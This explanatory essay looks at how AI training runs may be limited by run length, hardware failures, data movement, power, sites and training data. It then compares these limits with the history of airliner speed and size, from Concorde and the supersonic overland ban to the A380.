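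In the original analysis, rising budgets shortened the best run length to 6.5 months, because a developer that waits to start can also afford more chips. The later estimate leaves out rising budgets on the grounds that developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress. If developers can also adopt better algorithms mid-run, they have even less reason to wait, and the true limit would be longer.

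Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x unless developers add chips faster. Adding chips faster would require power to grow faster too. With compute growing 4.5x a year and energy efficiency improving 1.4x a year, power would need to grow 3.2x a year instead of 2.3x. The limit on duration therefore slows growth or requires larger clusters, but it cannot stop growth by itself.

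### Failures in large clusters

Larger clusters break down more often, as larger steam units did. The best-known record comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The cluster had 16,384 H100 chips (GPUs), according to *MoFa* (2025). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions.

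That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. Per GPU, it is one in almost six years, so the individual parts were quite reliable. The trouble is that one failure can stop all 16,384 chips. If failures are independent, the average time between them is

*M* = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day).

A cluster with twice as many chips runs for half as long between failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) checked this relationship against 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, covering 4 million jobs. The relationship fitted the records well for jobs using between 32 and about 4,000 GPUs. The paper extrapolates to a failure every 1.8 hours with 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes with 131,072.

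Reliability has improved since Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. The next table extends both rates to larger clusters.

| GPUs in the run | Time between failures at Llama 3's rate | At the later job's rate |
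|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |

Developers protect a run by saving its state at intervals, which they call checkpointing. After a failure, the cluster restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work but take time to save. If saving takes *w* minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is approximately √(2*wM*). If a restart takes *u* minutes and the interval is *t*, Kokolis and colleagues approximate the share of time spent on useful training as

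[1 − (*u* + *t*/2)/*M*] / (1 + *w*/*t*).

At Llama 3's failure rate, if a restart and a save each take five minutes, the best interval between saves is 43 minutes, and the cluster does useful work 77 percent of the time. Reducing the save to half a minute raises this to 90 percent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports more than 90 percent, which Meta reached partly by shortening startup and checkpointing. With the same half-minute save on 100,000 GPUs, the formula gives only 68 percent. With a million GPUs, the next failure would usually happen before a five-minute restart had finished, and the run would make almost no progress.

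Restarts also take longer in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. With 100,000 GPUs, they expected a failure every 18 minutes and a full recovery to take up to ten minutes. Ten-minute recoveries would leave only 44 percent of the time for training, compared with about 96 percent for the 32,000-GPU job. At those rates, the additional 68,000 GPUs would add only as much work as about 13,000 GPUs training without interruption.

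The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 would fail every 50 minutes, and the same ten-minute recovery would take up 20 percent of the time instead of 56 percent. But failure rates vary a great deal. In one research cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year, as engineers fixed one fault and another appeared.

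Newer systems can lose less training time to each failure. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how the Chinese company behind TikTok saves a checkpoint after every training step, with less than 0.9 percent overhead, and keeps tested spare machines ready. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

The alternative is to keep a failure from stopping the whole cluster. Meta's new system divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue with slightly less data per step. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero to its first step. After that step, all the copies match again. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three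 and raised the estimated share of useful time from 44 to 80 percent. By that estimate, the 68,000 extra GPUs would do the work of 49,000.

Power engineers had no equivalent remedy, because a turbine with a cracked blade cannot keep running on the others. Still, the evidence for Meta's system is limited. The researchers had the resources for only one experiment at full scale, and they tested the effect on model quality with 256 GPUs. The system also would not be enough for a million GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate, a failure would occur every three minutes, and if each one stalled training for three minutes, no time would be left for training. Developers would need more reliable parts, shorter stalls or both. So far, failures have slowed growth by reducing what each additional chip contributes, and engineers have recovered much of the loss.

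### Moving data between chips

Even a cluster that never failed would lose efficiency as it grew, because its chips have to exchange data. In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter. Developers divide this work in several ways at once. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the batch. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips, and tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within a layer. Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, was trained on 4,096 GPUs as 64 copies, each divided into eight pipeline stages, with each stage split across eight GPUs. Some models also contain alternative sub-networks, called experts, which developers can place on separate chips.

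Splitting the same work across more chips leaves each chip with smaller matrices to multiply. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations but only 3*d*² reads and writes to memory, so as *d* shrinks, the arithmetic falls faster than the data traffic. On an H100, the two take equal time when *d* is about 900. If the matrices are much smaller, the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory. The links between chips create a similar bottleneck.

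*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) simulated three-month runs, using a program to search for the fastest way to divide each one among GPUs. It set the threshold at the run size where chips fall below 80 percent of the speed that a single GPU can sustain. For H100s training a conventional model, the threshold is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. It is slightly higher for older A100s, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than the bandwidth of its memory and links. A faster chip can therefore reduce the size of the largest run that a cluster can carry out efficiently.

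Training runs can grow beyond this threshold, but each unit of compute costs more. Once bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation falls roughly as the number of chips to the power of −1/3 or −1/4, so doubling the cluster gives only about 1.6 or 1.7 times the compute.

Latency, the minimum delay before a message arrives or a calculation begins, sets a harder limit. A model with *N* parameters needs about 20*N* tokens of training data for the best use of compute, according to a widely used rule called the Chinchilla scaling law. With a batch of *B* tokens, training takes 20*N*/*B* steps. Each step must pass through all *L* blocks of the model in both directions, with two matrix multiplications per block, so it cannot take less than 4*L* times the latency *t*ₗ. For a run of duration *t*, the largest possible model is

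*N* = *tB* / (80*Lt*ₗ).

Epoch AI estimates that latency limits a three-month run to a model of 400 trillion parameters and about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, assuming a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 blocks and a latency of 9 microseconds. More chips would not raise this limit, because the training steps have to follow one another. A longer run would, since the latency limit rises with the square of the run's duration. The efficiency threshold does too under its simplified formula, so an 8.6-month run could be about eight times as large as a three-month one.

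Larger batches raise both limits because training takes fewer steps and each step has more work that can run in parallel. The permitted compute rises with the square of *B*/*L*, so doubling the batch at the same depth quadruples it. But beyond the critical batch size, the gradient is already so precise that more data per step barely improves it. The limits depend heavily on how fast this critical size grows with the model, as the table shows for conventional models trained on H100s for three months.

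| Assumption | Compute at which efficiency falls below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline: batch grows as compute to the power of 1/6 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Baseline with latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Baseline with the fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Batch grows as training tokens to the power of 0.47 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
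| Batch grows as compute to the power of 0.33 | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The 0.47 exponent comes from a 2024 study that appeared days before the simulations. Since compute-optimal training data grows as the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.47 for data is equivalent to about 0.24 for compute, which is between the other two. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that the critical batch size rises as a power of the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a new scaling law to a large set of runs and reports that it matches earlier findings on critical batch size. This evidence makes the baseline of 2 × 10^28 look cautious, although every such law extrapolates from much smaller runs. Developers already use larger batches than the simple calculation assumes. Meta raised Llama 3's batch size from 4 million to 16 million tokens during training, which would allow 16 times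 as much compute under the latency formula.

The baseline threshold is 40 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. If the compute of the largest run grows 5x a year from July 2025, it would reach the threshold in late 2027. The latency limit is much further away, and developers would probably run out of money before reaching it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of only 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Data movement could therefore make growth more expensive within a few years, but is unlikely to stop growth this decade.

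### Sites, power and construction time

A cluster also needs a building and a power supply. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If the chips run at 40 percent of that rate, the two sites could support the following runs.

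| Site | Capacity, H100-equivalents | Three-month run | Eight-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Hyperion, planned for January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^28 FLOP |

Colossus 2's owner could train a model with about ten times Grok 4's compute by using the whole site for three months. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, a run in January 2028 would need 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP. Hyperion could provide that only if every chip were used for one run for more than seven months. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the largest site would grow by about 2.2x a year, much more slowly than training compute has grown. Developers can keep up the faster pace for a while by giving the flagship run more time and a larger share of a site, but they can increase both only so far.

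Building a data centre takes longer than training a model in it. Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years, and local opposition can add to that. If training compute grows 5x a year, it increases 29-fold in that time, so a developer has to commit to a site when its largest training run is still far smaller than the runs the site is meant for. Turbine makers took a similar risk when they designed larger machines by extrapolating from smaller ones. The risk is smaller for a data centre, because its owner can install chips in stages and use them for other work if a very large run disappoints.

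Power is often harder to obtain than floor space. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the owner of Colossus 2 was approaching 1.44 million GPUs in operation. To bring its systems fully online, the company was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant, which is slightly less than the output of the largest American steam unit of 1972. A private plant adds to the cost but lets a developer grow beyond what the local grid can offer.

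A synchronised cluster is also difficult for a power grid to supply, because demand can change by tens of megawatts almost instantly when all the chips pause together to save a checkpoint or wait for a message. Meta had this problem with Llama 3 and expected it to continue with larger models.

Sites therefore limit how fast training runs can grow over the next two years more than how large they can eventually become. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* noted in 2024 that companies were already discussing campuses of 1–5 gigawatts by 2030, and estimated that these could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

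### One run on several sites

Developers can exceed the capacity of any one site by spreading a training run over several. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both done this. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute.

Data parallelism lets a single training run span several buildings. Chips that share the arithmetic of a layer have to communicate many times in every step, but separate copies of a model only need to combine their gradients once per step. Meta's network of more than 100,000 GPUs already fills several neighbouring buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, according to Salpekar and colleagues, so Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings.

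Greater distances between sites add little delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, whereas a training step in Meta's system lasts about 20 seconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, a gradient stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 4 terabytes. To combine gradients from many sites, each site must receive about twice that amount, and doing so within a 20-second step requires a connection of about 3.2 terabits per second. Larger batches would lower this requirement by making steps longer and exchanges less frequent.

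Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a network of data centers across the United States could draw 2–45 gigawatts and support training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, given enough bandwidth between sites. Most of that range lies above the baseline threshold for data movement, so a developer could find enough power for a run that its chips could not carry out efficiently.

Unlike a steam unit, a training run can span several sites. If the largest campus stopped growing at 5 gigawatts, the largest training run could still get bigger.

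### Training data

Data limits what a developer gains from a larger run. Under the Chinchilla rule, a conventional model with *N* parameters needs about 20*N* tokens of data and 120*N*² FLOP of compute. The data requirement therefore grows with the square root of compute, so when compute grows 5x a year, the text needed grows about 2.2x. A run the size of Grok 4 would ideally use about 40 trillion tokens, and one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would use about 260 trillion. These figures are only benchmarks, because developers often train smaller models on more data to make them cheaper to run.

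In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the central estimate is right, a compute-optimal run would need nearly all of this text at about the scale where the baseline simulation predicts data-movement problems. Because compute grows with the square of the data in such runs, the ends of the interval would raise or lower the compute at which the text runs out by a factor of about ten.

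A developer that reached the limit could still train a larger model on the same text, repeat the text more often, or add images, video and private data. The first option also eases the latency problem, because less data per parameter means fewer steps for a given amount of compute. But Epoch AI points out that undertrained models gain less capability from the same compute. OpenAI's researchers have said that data, rather than compute, became the constraint on some aspects of GPT-4.5.

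Developers can also use compute to produce data. Meta reports that models generated most of the data it used to fine-tune Llama 3 after its main training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and the successful attempts guide further training. Developers can keep increasing this compute after human text runs short, although its value depends on how well they can check the answers.

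## Airliners, which became neither faster nor larger

Airliners stopped getting faster after engineers had shown how to double their speed. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has flown faster than sound since. Airliners stopped getting larger a generation later with the A380, which Airbus delivered for only fourteen years. Both aircraft worked as intended, unlike the largest steam turbines, but few airlines bought them.

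### From the DC-3 to Mach 0.85

For three decades each new type of airliner was much faster than the last. The DC-3 cruised twice as fast as the Ford Tri-Motor of the 1920s, and the piston airliners of the late 1940s were nearly twice as fast as the DC-3, according to AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?*. The Comet, the first jet airliner, was almost 50 percent faster still. The table gives approximate speeds. A Mach number is speed divided by the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising altitude.

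| Aircraft | Entered service | Cruise speed |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 330 km/h |
| Comet | 1952 | 800 km/h |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | up to 965 km/h |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2,120 km/h (Mach 2) |
| Current airliners | – | 830–900 km/h (Mach 0.78–0.85) |

From the DC-3 to the 707, cruise speed grew by about 5 percent a year. Apart from Concorde, airliners have not become faster in the 68 years since. Some current aircraft, including the Boeing 787, cruise slightly slower than the 707 did, as MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85* (2026) points out.

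Aircraft technology kept improving. AVweb estimated in the mid-2010s that engines and airframes had become a third more efficient since 1970, while aircraft still flew at about the same speed. Manufacturers used the improvement to save fuel, partly for aerodynamic reasons.

### What speed costs in fuel

In level flight, an aircraft's lift equals its weight, and the thrust of its engines equals its drag. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio (*L*/*D*) of 17 therefore needs thrust equal to one seventeenth of its weight. Let *c* be the weight of fuel that the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust. At weight *W*, the aircraft then burns *cW*/(*L*/*D*) of fuel per hour and covers a distance *V*. Because it gets lighter as it burns fuel, adding up the distance over a whole cruise produces a logarithm. The result is the Breguet range equation:

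range = (*V*/*c*) × (*L*/*D*) × ln(*W*₁/*W*₂),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights at the start and end of the cruise.

Flying faster would save fuel if *c* and *L*/*D* stayed the same at every speed, but they change near Mach 0.85. Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so parts of the flow exceed the speed of sound before the aircraft does, and the resulting shock waves add drag. Designers sweep wings backwards to delay this drag rise, but they can't eliminate it. An aircraft flying at Mach 0.90 instead of Mach 0.85 covers 6 percent more distance per hour, so its range shrinks if *L*/*D* falls by more than 6 percent, even if *c* stays the same.

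Concorde flew well beyond the drag rise. The next table compares it with a Boeing 747, using typical engineering values.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed, *V* | 2,120 km/h | 900 km/h |
| Fuel burned per hour per unit of thrust, *c* | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, *L*/*D* | 7.1 | 17 |
| (*V*/*c*) × (*L*/*D*) | 12,500 km | 25,500 km |

Concorde was less efficient than the 747 because its lift-to-drag ratio was less than half as high. Its engines burned twice as much fuel per hour for the same thrust, but they carried the aircraft more than twice as far in that hour, so the ratio of speed to specific fuel consumption, *V*/*c*, was 18 percent higher than for the 747.

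New York to London is about 5,550 km. Rearranging the equation, the fuel for a cruise of distance *R* is

*W*₂ × (*e*^(*R*/*X*) − 1),

where *X* is the last row of the table. If Concorde finishes the cruise weighing 100 tonnes and a 747-400 finishes it weighing 235 tonnes, each burns 56–57 tonnes on the way. But Concorde had 100 seats, and the 747-400 typically has 416. Concorde therefore burned about 560 kg per seat and the 747 about 140 kg, a ratio of four to one.

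The calculation leaves out take-off, climb and the acceleration through Mach 1, which took a lot of fuel in Concorde, so the true ratio was probably higher. MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in military jets, puts it at four to five. It also claims that Concorde burned four times as much fuel per hour as a 747 while carrying a quarter as many passengers, which would imply a ratio of nearly seven. The estimate of four to five fits the aerodynamics better.

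Concorde travelled about as far on a tonne of fuel at Mach 0.93 as at Mach 2, according to a contributor to a forum discussion collected in *Posts about "Fuel Burn"*. Its drag was lower at the slower speed, but it covered less distance per hour, and its engines suited fast flight. On any route where it had to stay below the speed of sound, an airline would therefore pay for about as much fuel as at Mach 2, but the journey would take as long as on a 747.

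### The price of an hour saved

Concorde flew from New York to London in just under 3.5 hours, compared with about 7 hours today, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). In the worked example, it burned an extra 420 kg of fuel per seat, or 120 kg for each hour saved. Each hour saved therefore costs $36 per seat when fuel is $300 per tonne, and $108 when it is $900. Real fuel prices varied across roughly this range between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s.

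American transport agencies valued an hour of a business air traveller's time at about $60 in the mid-2010s, and a leisure traveller's at about $35. An average business traveller would therefore have paid for the extra fuel when fuel was cheap, but not when it was expensive. Concorde's designers started work when fuel was cheap, but the aircraft entered service after the 1973 oil crisis.

Concorde passengers paid far more than the cost of fuel. AVweb puts a transatlantic return fare in the aircraft's later years at up to $15,000 in mid-2010s dollars, when an ordinary return cost about $1,200. The extra $13,800 saved passengers about seven hours over the two flights, so each hour saved cost nearly $2,000. Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* puts the fare at $20,000, or about $2,700 per hour saved.

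But most Concorde passengers would otherwise have flown in first or business class, so a comparison with the economy fare exaggerates what they paid for speed. If the alternative cost $7,000, the price of each hour saved falls to about $1,100. Someone who earns that much per hour makes over $2 million in a normal working year. Fares also reflected what the airlines thought their passengers would pay, so they don't measure cost. They do indicate how small the market was at prices the airlines found worth charging.

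Speed also has diminishing returns, because passengers value the time it saves, and each doubling saves half as much as the one before. On the New York–London distance, doubling a DC-3's speed saves 8.4 hours of cruising. Doubling today's 900 km/h would save 3.1 hours, and doubling it again would save 1.5 hours. Boeing planned to outdo Concorde with the 2707, a Mach 3 airliner for 200–300 passengers, but going from Concorde's Mach 2 to Mach 3 would have saved less than an hour across the Atlantic. Passengers would still have spent as long in airports and traffic.

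### Fourteen aircraft to pay for a whole programme

Before Concorde entered service, governments and airlines expected a large market. The US Federal Aviation Administration predicted that airlines could buy as many as 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. When Concorde first flew in 1969, sixteen airlines held 74 non-binding options on it. Only the British and French state airlines bought the aircraft, and 14 entered service.

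Such a small fleet could not repay the development cost. The two governments had estimated this at £70 million in 1962, but by 1976 it had reached £1.5–2.1 billion, or £107–150 million for each aircraft in service. Spread over 200 aircraft, it would have been £7.5–10.5 million each. High costs kept the market small, so the fixed costs were divided among few aircraft.

Accounts of Concorde's profitability differ. MiGFlug claims that the airlines lost money on it for most of its life, while AVweb reports that the nine aircraft still flying in 2003 were supposedly profitable or at least breaking even. Both may be right about different periods. But airline profits would not show that Concorde recovered its development costs, which taxpayers had paid. An airline that gets its aircraft cheaply can make a profit at fares that would never repay a manufacturer.

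Concorde's retirement had more immediate causes. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people and grounded the fleet for over a year, and premium travel across the Atlantic collapsed after the attacks of September 2001. The manufacturer withdrew support in 2003 because maintenance costs for the 1960s design were expected to be high. These events explain why service ended that year, but airlines had decided a quarter of a century earlier not to order more Concordes.

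### Did the overland ban decide the matter?

In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special authorisation. People on the ground hear the shock waves from a supersonic aircraft as a sonic boom. The government had tested the public's reaction to these booms in the 1960s and 1970s, and the complaints led to the ban.

FEE's *Innovation for commercial flight has died off* (2016), an article from an American free-market foundation, argues that the ban destroyed the incentive to develop new supersonic airliners. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company developing one, argues in more detail that the natural first product was a small business jet, because a small aircraft is easier to quieten and its buyers already pay to save time. But 75 percent of business-jet miles are over land, so under the ban few customers would pay extra for speed they could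 rarely use. On this account, the ban removed a first step that could have led to better airliners.

Boom also suspects that the real aim was to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, since a government worried about noise would have limited noise instead of speed. The FAA gives a different reason in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), its proposal to replace the ban. In 1973 it had no reliable way to monitor and control booms, and researchers could not identify a level that the public would accept. Both organisations have an interest in their version, but the FAA acknowledged in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground.

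Boom's own account of Concorde weakens the claim that the ban was decisive. It describes the aircraft's economics as unworkable and says the Boeing 2707's would have been worse. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, two years before the ban, although anyone following the sonic boom tests could already have expected restrictions. The ban also left Concorde's best market open. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*, written by a former passenger, notes that the Atlantic route never needed overland permission. London–New York had many wealthy travellers, yet it supported only a handful of aircraft.

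From New York to Los Angeles, about 3,980 km, Concorde would have burned 280 kg more fuel per seat than a 747 and saved 2.5 hours. That is about 110 kg for each hour saved, much the same as across the Atlantic. Permission to fly supersonically over land would therefore have opened more routes without much reducing the extra fuel needed to save an hour on any of them. It would have helped mainly by spreading development costs over more aircraft.

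Two airlines tried overland services, but neither was a good test of demand for supersonic travel over land. Braniff flew Concorde between Washington and Dallas in 1979–80, just below the speed of sound, and ended the service within a year and a half, which showed only that few people wanted Concorde without its speed. In the Soviet Union, where the government allowed supersonic flights over land, Aeroflot flew the Tupolev Tu-144 between Moscow and Alma-Ata and stopped after 55 passenger flights. The Tu-144 was so unreliable that the service could have failed even if demand had been strong.

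Economics alone was therefore probably enough to stop Concorde and any larger successor of that period. The ban is a better explanation for the absence of supersonic business jets, though the evidence is mixed. Gulfstream and the Russian design bureau Sukhoi worked on one in the early 1990s but abandoned it because of delays and a limited market. Aerion, another American company, planned to deliver one by 2020 but closed in 2021 for lack of money. Because the ban was in force throughout, nobody can tell how large the market would have been without it.

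### The new rule and the new aircraft

The United States is now replacing the ban. An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to repeal it by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed the deadline and signed a proposed rule on 30 June 2026. The rule would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure change on the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde's boom.

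The main way to meet this limit is a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at altitude, which bends shock waves upwards. If the aircraft is slow enough, they turn back before reaching the surface. With no wind, this requires the aircraft to fly more slowly than sound travels at ground level. In a standard atmosphere, the maximum Mach number is

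1,225 km/h ÷ 1,062 km/h ≈ 1.15.

Favourable winds and temperatures can raise the figure somewhat. Boom demonstrated the technique with its XB-1 test aircraft in February 2025.

An airliner flying at Mach 1.15 would be only about a third faster than current ones. It would save about 70 minutes of cruising between New York and Los Angeles, compared with more than two hours at Mach 1.7, the speed Boom plans for its airliner. It would also face much of the drag of supersonic flight. The proposal would remove a speed limit, but airliners still could not fly over land at speeds near Concorde's.

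Lifting the ban on supersonic flights over land would not be enough to put a new airliner into service. The FAA still has to set noise standards for take-off and landing, and it does not expect a manufacturer to apply for certification on the basis of the first rule, which lifts the ban, alone. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the agency aims to complete both sets of rules by mid-2027. In March 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the FAA to allow boom-free supersonic flights and sent it to the Senate.

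NASA is working on a way to fly faster over land with its experimental X-59, whose shape spreads out the shock waves so that people below should hear a soft thump. The aircraft first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026 (NASA, 2026) and reached its planned cruise of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). NASA still has to measure the sound and find out how people respond to it. El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026) described that stage as still ahead in October. The FAA's proposal would not allow even a soft boom above its limit, and the international standard for quieter booms is not due until 2031.

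Boom's planned airliner, Overture, will be a better test of whether passengers will pay for speed. The company intends it to carry 60–80 people at Mach 1.7 for about the price of a business-class ticket, and claims a market for more than 1,000 aircraft even if they fly supersonically only over water. If that is right, new materials and engines would have made the aircraft viable, and the ban on supersonic flight over land was not its main obstacle.

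Boom has yet to demonstrate those economics. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine makers declined to take part, so Boom is developing its own engine, and first ran the core of a prototype on 21 November 2026. New Atlas counts 130 orders and pre-orders, but UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* describes the airlines' agreements as conditional, with deposits of undisclosed size. Boom's chief executive has conceded that Overture may arrive a year or two after its 2029 target. To help pay for Overture, the company plans to sell a 42 MW version of the engine as a generator for AI data centres, although the generator's launch customer cancelled a $1.25 billion order in September.

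### From the 707 to the A380

While speed stayed the same, airliners kept getting larger. Wilson measures an aircraft's capacity by multiplying the passengers it typically carries by its range.

| Aircraft | Year | Passengers | Range | Capacity, passenger-km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 707-100 | 1958 | 110–140 | 6,700 km | 0.75 million |
| Boeing 747-300 | 1983 | 565–608 | 12,500 km | 7 million |
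| Airbus A380 | 2007 | 555–822 | over 15,000 km | 8.4 million |

On this measure, capacity grew by about 9 percent a year from 1958 to 1983 and by less than 1 percent a year from 1983 to 2007. Growth did slow, but these figures exaggerate the slowdown because the 747-300's figure of 565 passengers is for a cabin with little first- and business-class seating, while the A380's 555 is for a more spacious one. The later 747-400 can carry 416 passengers 13,450 km, a capacity of 5.6 million passenger-km, and the A380's capacity is 50 percent larger than that.

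Aircraft do not gain the same geometric advantage from size as boilers do. If a designer doubles every dimension of an aircraft, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to lift twice as much. Larger wings therefore need a heavier structure. Large aircraft save money instead by spreading the cost of pilots, landing slots and systems over more seats. In the 1970s and 1980s, they were also among the few aircraft that could fly the longest routes, and some airlines bought 747s more for their range than for their seats.

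### How two engines became enough

Safety rules favored large aircraft on ocean routes. Until 1985, American airlines had to keep twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed, while four-engine aircraft could fly directly across an ocean. In 1985 the FAA began allowing approved twins to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes, which opened most of the world's routes to them.

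Better engines made this possible. Suppose each engine fails at a rate of *p* per hour, a flight lasts *T* hours and the nearest airport is at most *t* hours away. If failures are independent, the chance of losing one engine and then the other before landing is approximately

2*pT* × *pt*.

If each engine on a twin-engine airliner fails once per 3,000 hours, the chance that one fails during an eight-hour flight and the other fails during a one-hour diversion is about 1 in 560,000. For 180-minute approval, regulators required a rate of about one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 52 million even with a three-hour diversion. The chance is proportional to the diversion time but to the square of the failure rate, so a 17-fold improvement in reliability outweighs a diversion three times as long. Contaminated fuel or a repeated maintenance error could still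 stop both engines together, so regulators also examined how each airline maintained and operated its aircraft.

Engines also became powerful enough for two to lift a large airliner. The largest engines on the Boeing 777 each produce about 115,000 pounds of thrust, more than eight times as much as an engine on the original 707. Engines kept getting larger after airliners had almost stopped growing, and this helped smaller aircraft compete because two engines cost less to maintain than four.

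### Efficiency without size

Lower fuel consumption also helped smaller aircraft by leaving more of their weight for useful load. For a 13,000 km flight, the Breguet equation gives a fuel share of 40 percent of starting weight for an aircraft with the 747's *X* of 25,500 km. If the empty aircraft makes up half the starting weight, 10 percent is left for passengers, cargo and reserves. A modern twin with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 and a fuel consumption of 0.52 has an *X* of about 34,600 km. With the same empty share, it needs only 31 percent of its starting weight as fuel and has 19 percent left. This near doubling of the useful load lets a medium-sized aircraft make money on routes that once needed a 747.

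With efficient twin-engine airliners, airlines could fly directly between cities with too few travellers to fill a very large aircraft. Many passengers no longer had to connect through a hub, a large airport where an airline gathers people from many smaller ones. A direct flight that eliminates a 3.5-hour connection saves as much time as Concorde did between New York and London, without flying any faster than other airliners, and usually saves fuel as well.

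On busy routes, the A380 could still be cheaper per passenger if it was full. Suppose it cost 10 percent less per seat to operate than a 300-seat twin. If the twin fills 85 percent of its seats, or 255, the A380 must fill 76.5 percent, or 425, to match its cost per passenger. An airline that chooses the A380 also gives up flexibility, since it could instead fly two twins at different times of day and withdraw one in a quiet season.

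Newer engines reduced that advantage. According to MiGFlug, the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 burn 20 percent less fuel per seat than aircraft of the 1990s. If fuel is 30 percent of operating cost, a twin-engine aircraft that burns 20 percent less fuel costs 6 percent less to operate. The A380's assumed saving of 10 percent then shrinks to about 4 percent, and the A380 needs about 450 passengers to break even with the twin. These savings are illustrative, but they show that smaller aircraft needed only a modest efficiency gain to erode the A380's advantage.

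Airbus sold far fewer A380s than it had expected. When it launched the programme in 2000, it forecast that airlines would buy more than 1,200 very large aircraft over twenty years. It delivered 251 A380s, 123 of them to Emirates, whose hub in Dubai suited large aircraft. In February 2019, after Emirates cut its remaining order, Airbus announced that it would end production, and it delivered the last A380 in December 2021. Boeing delivered its last 747, a freighter, in January 2023. By then airlines had received about 1,000 twin-engine 787s, a model that entered service in 2011.

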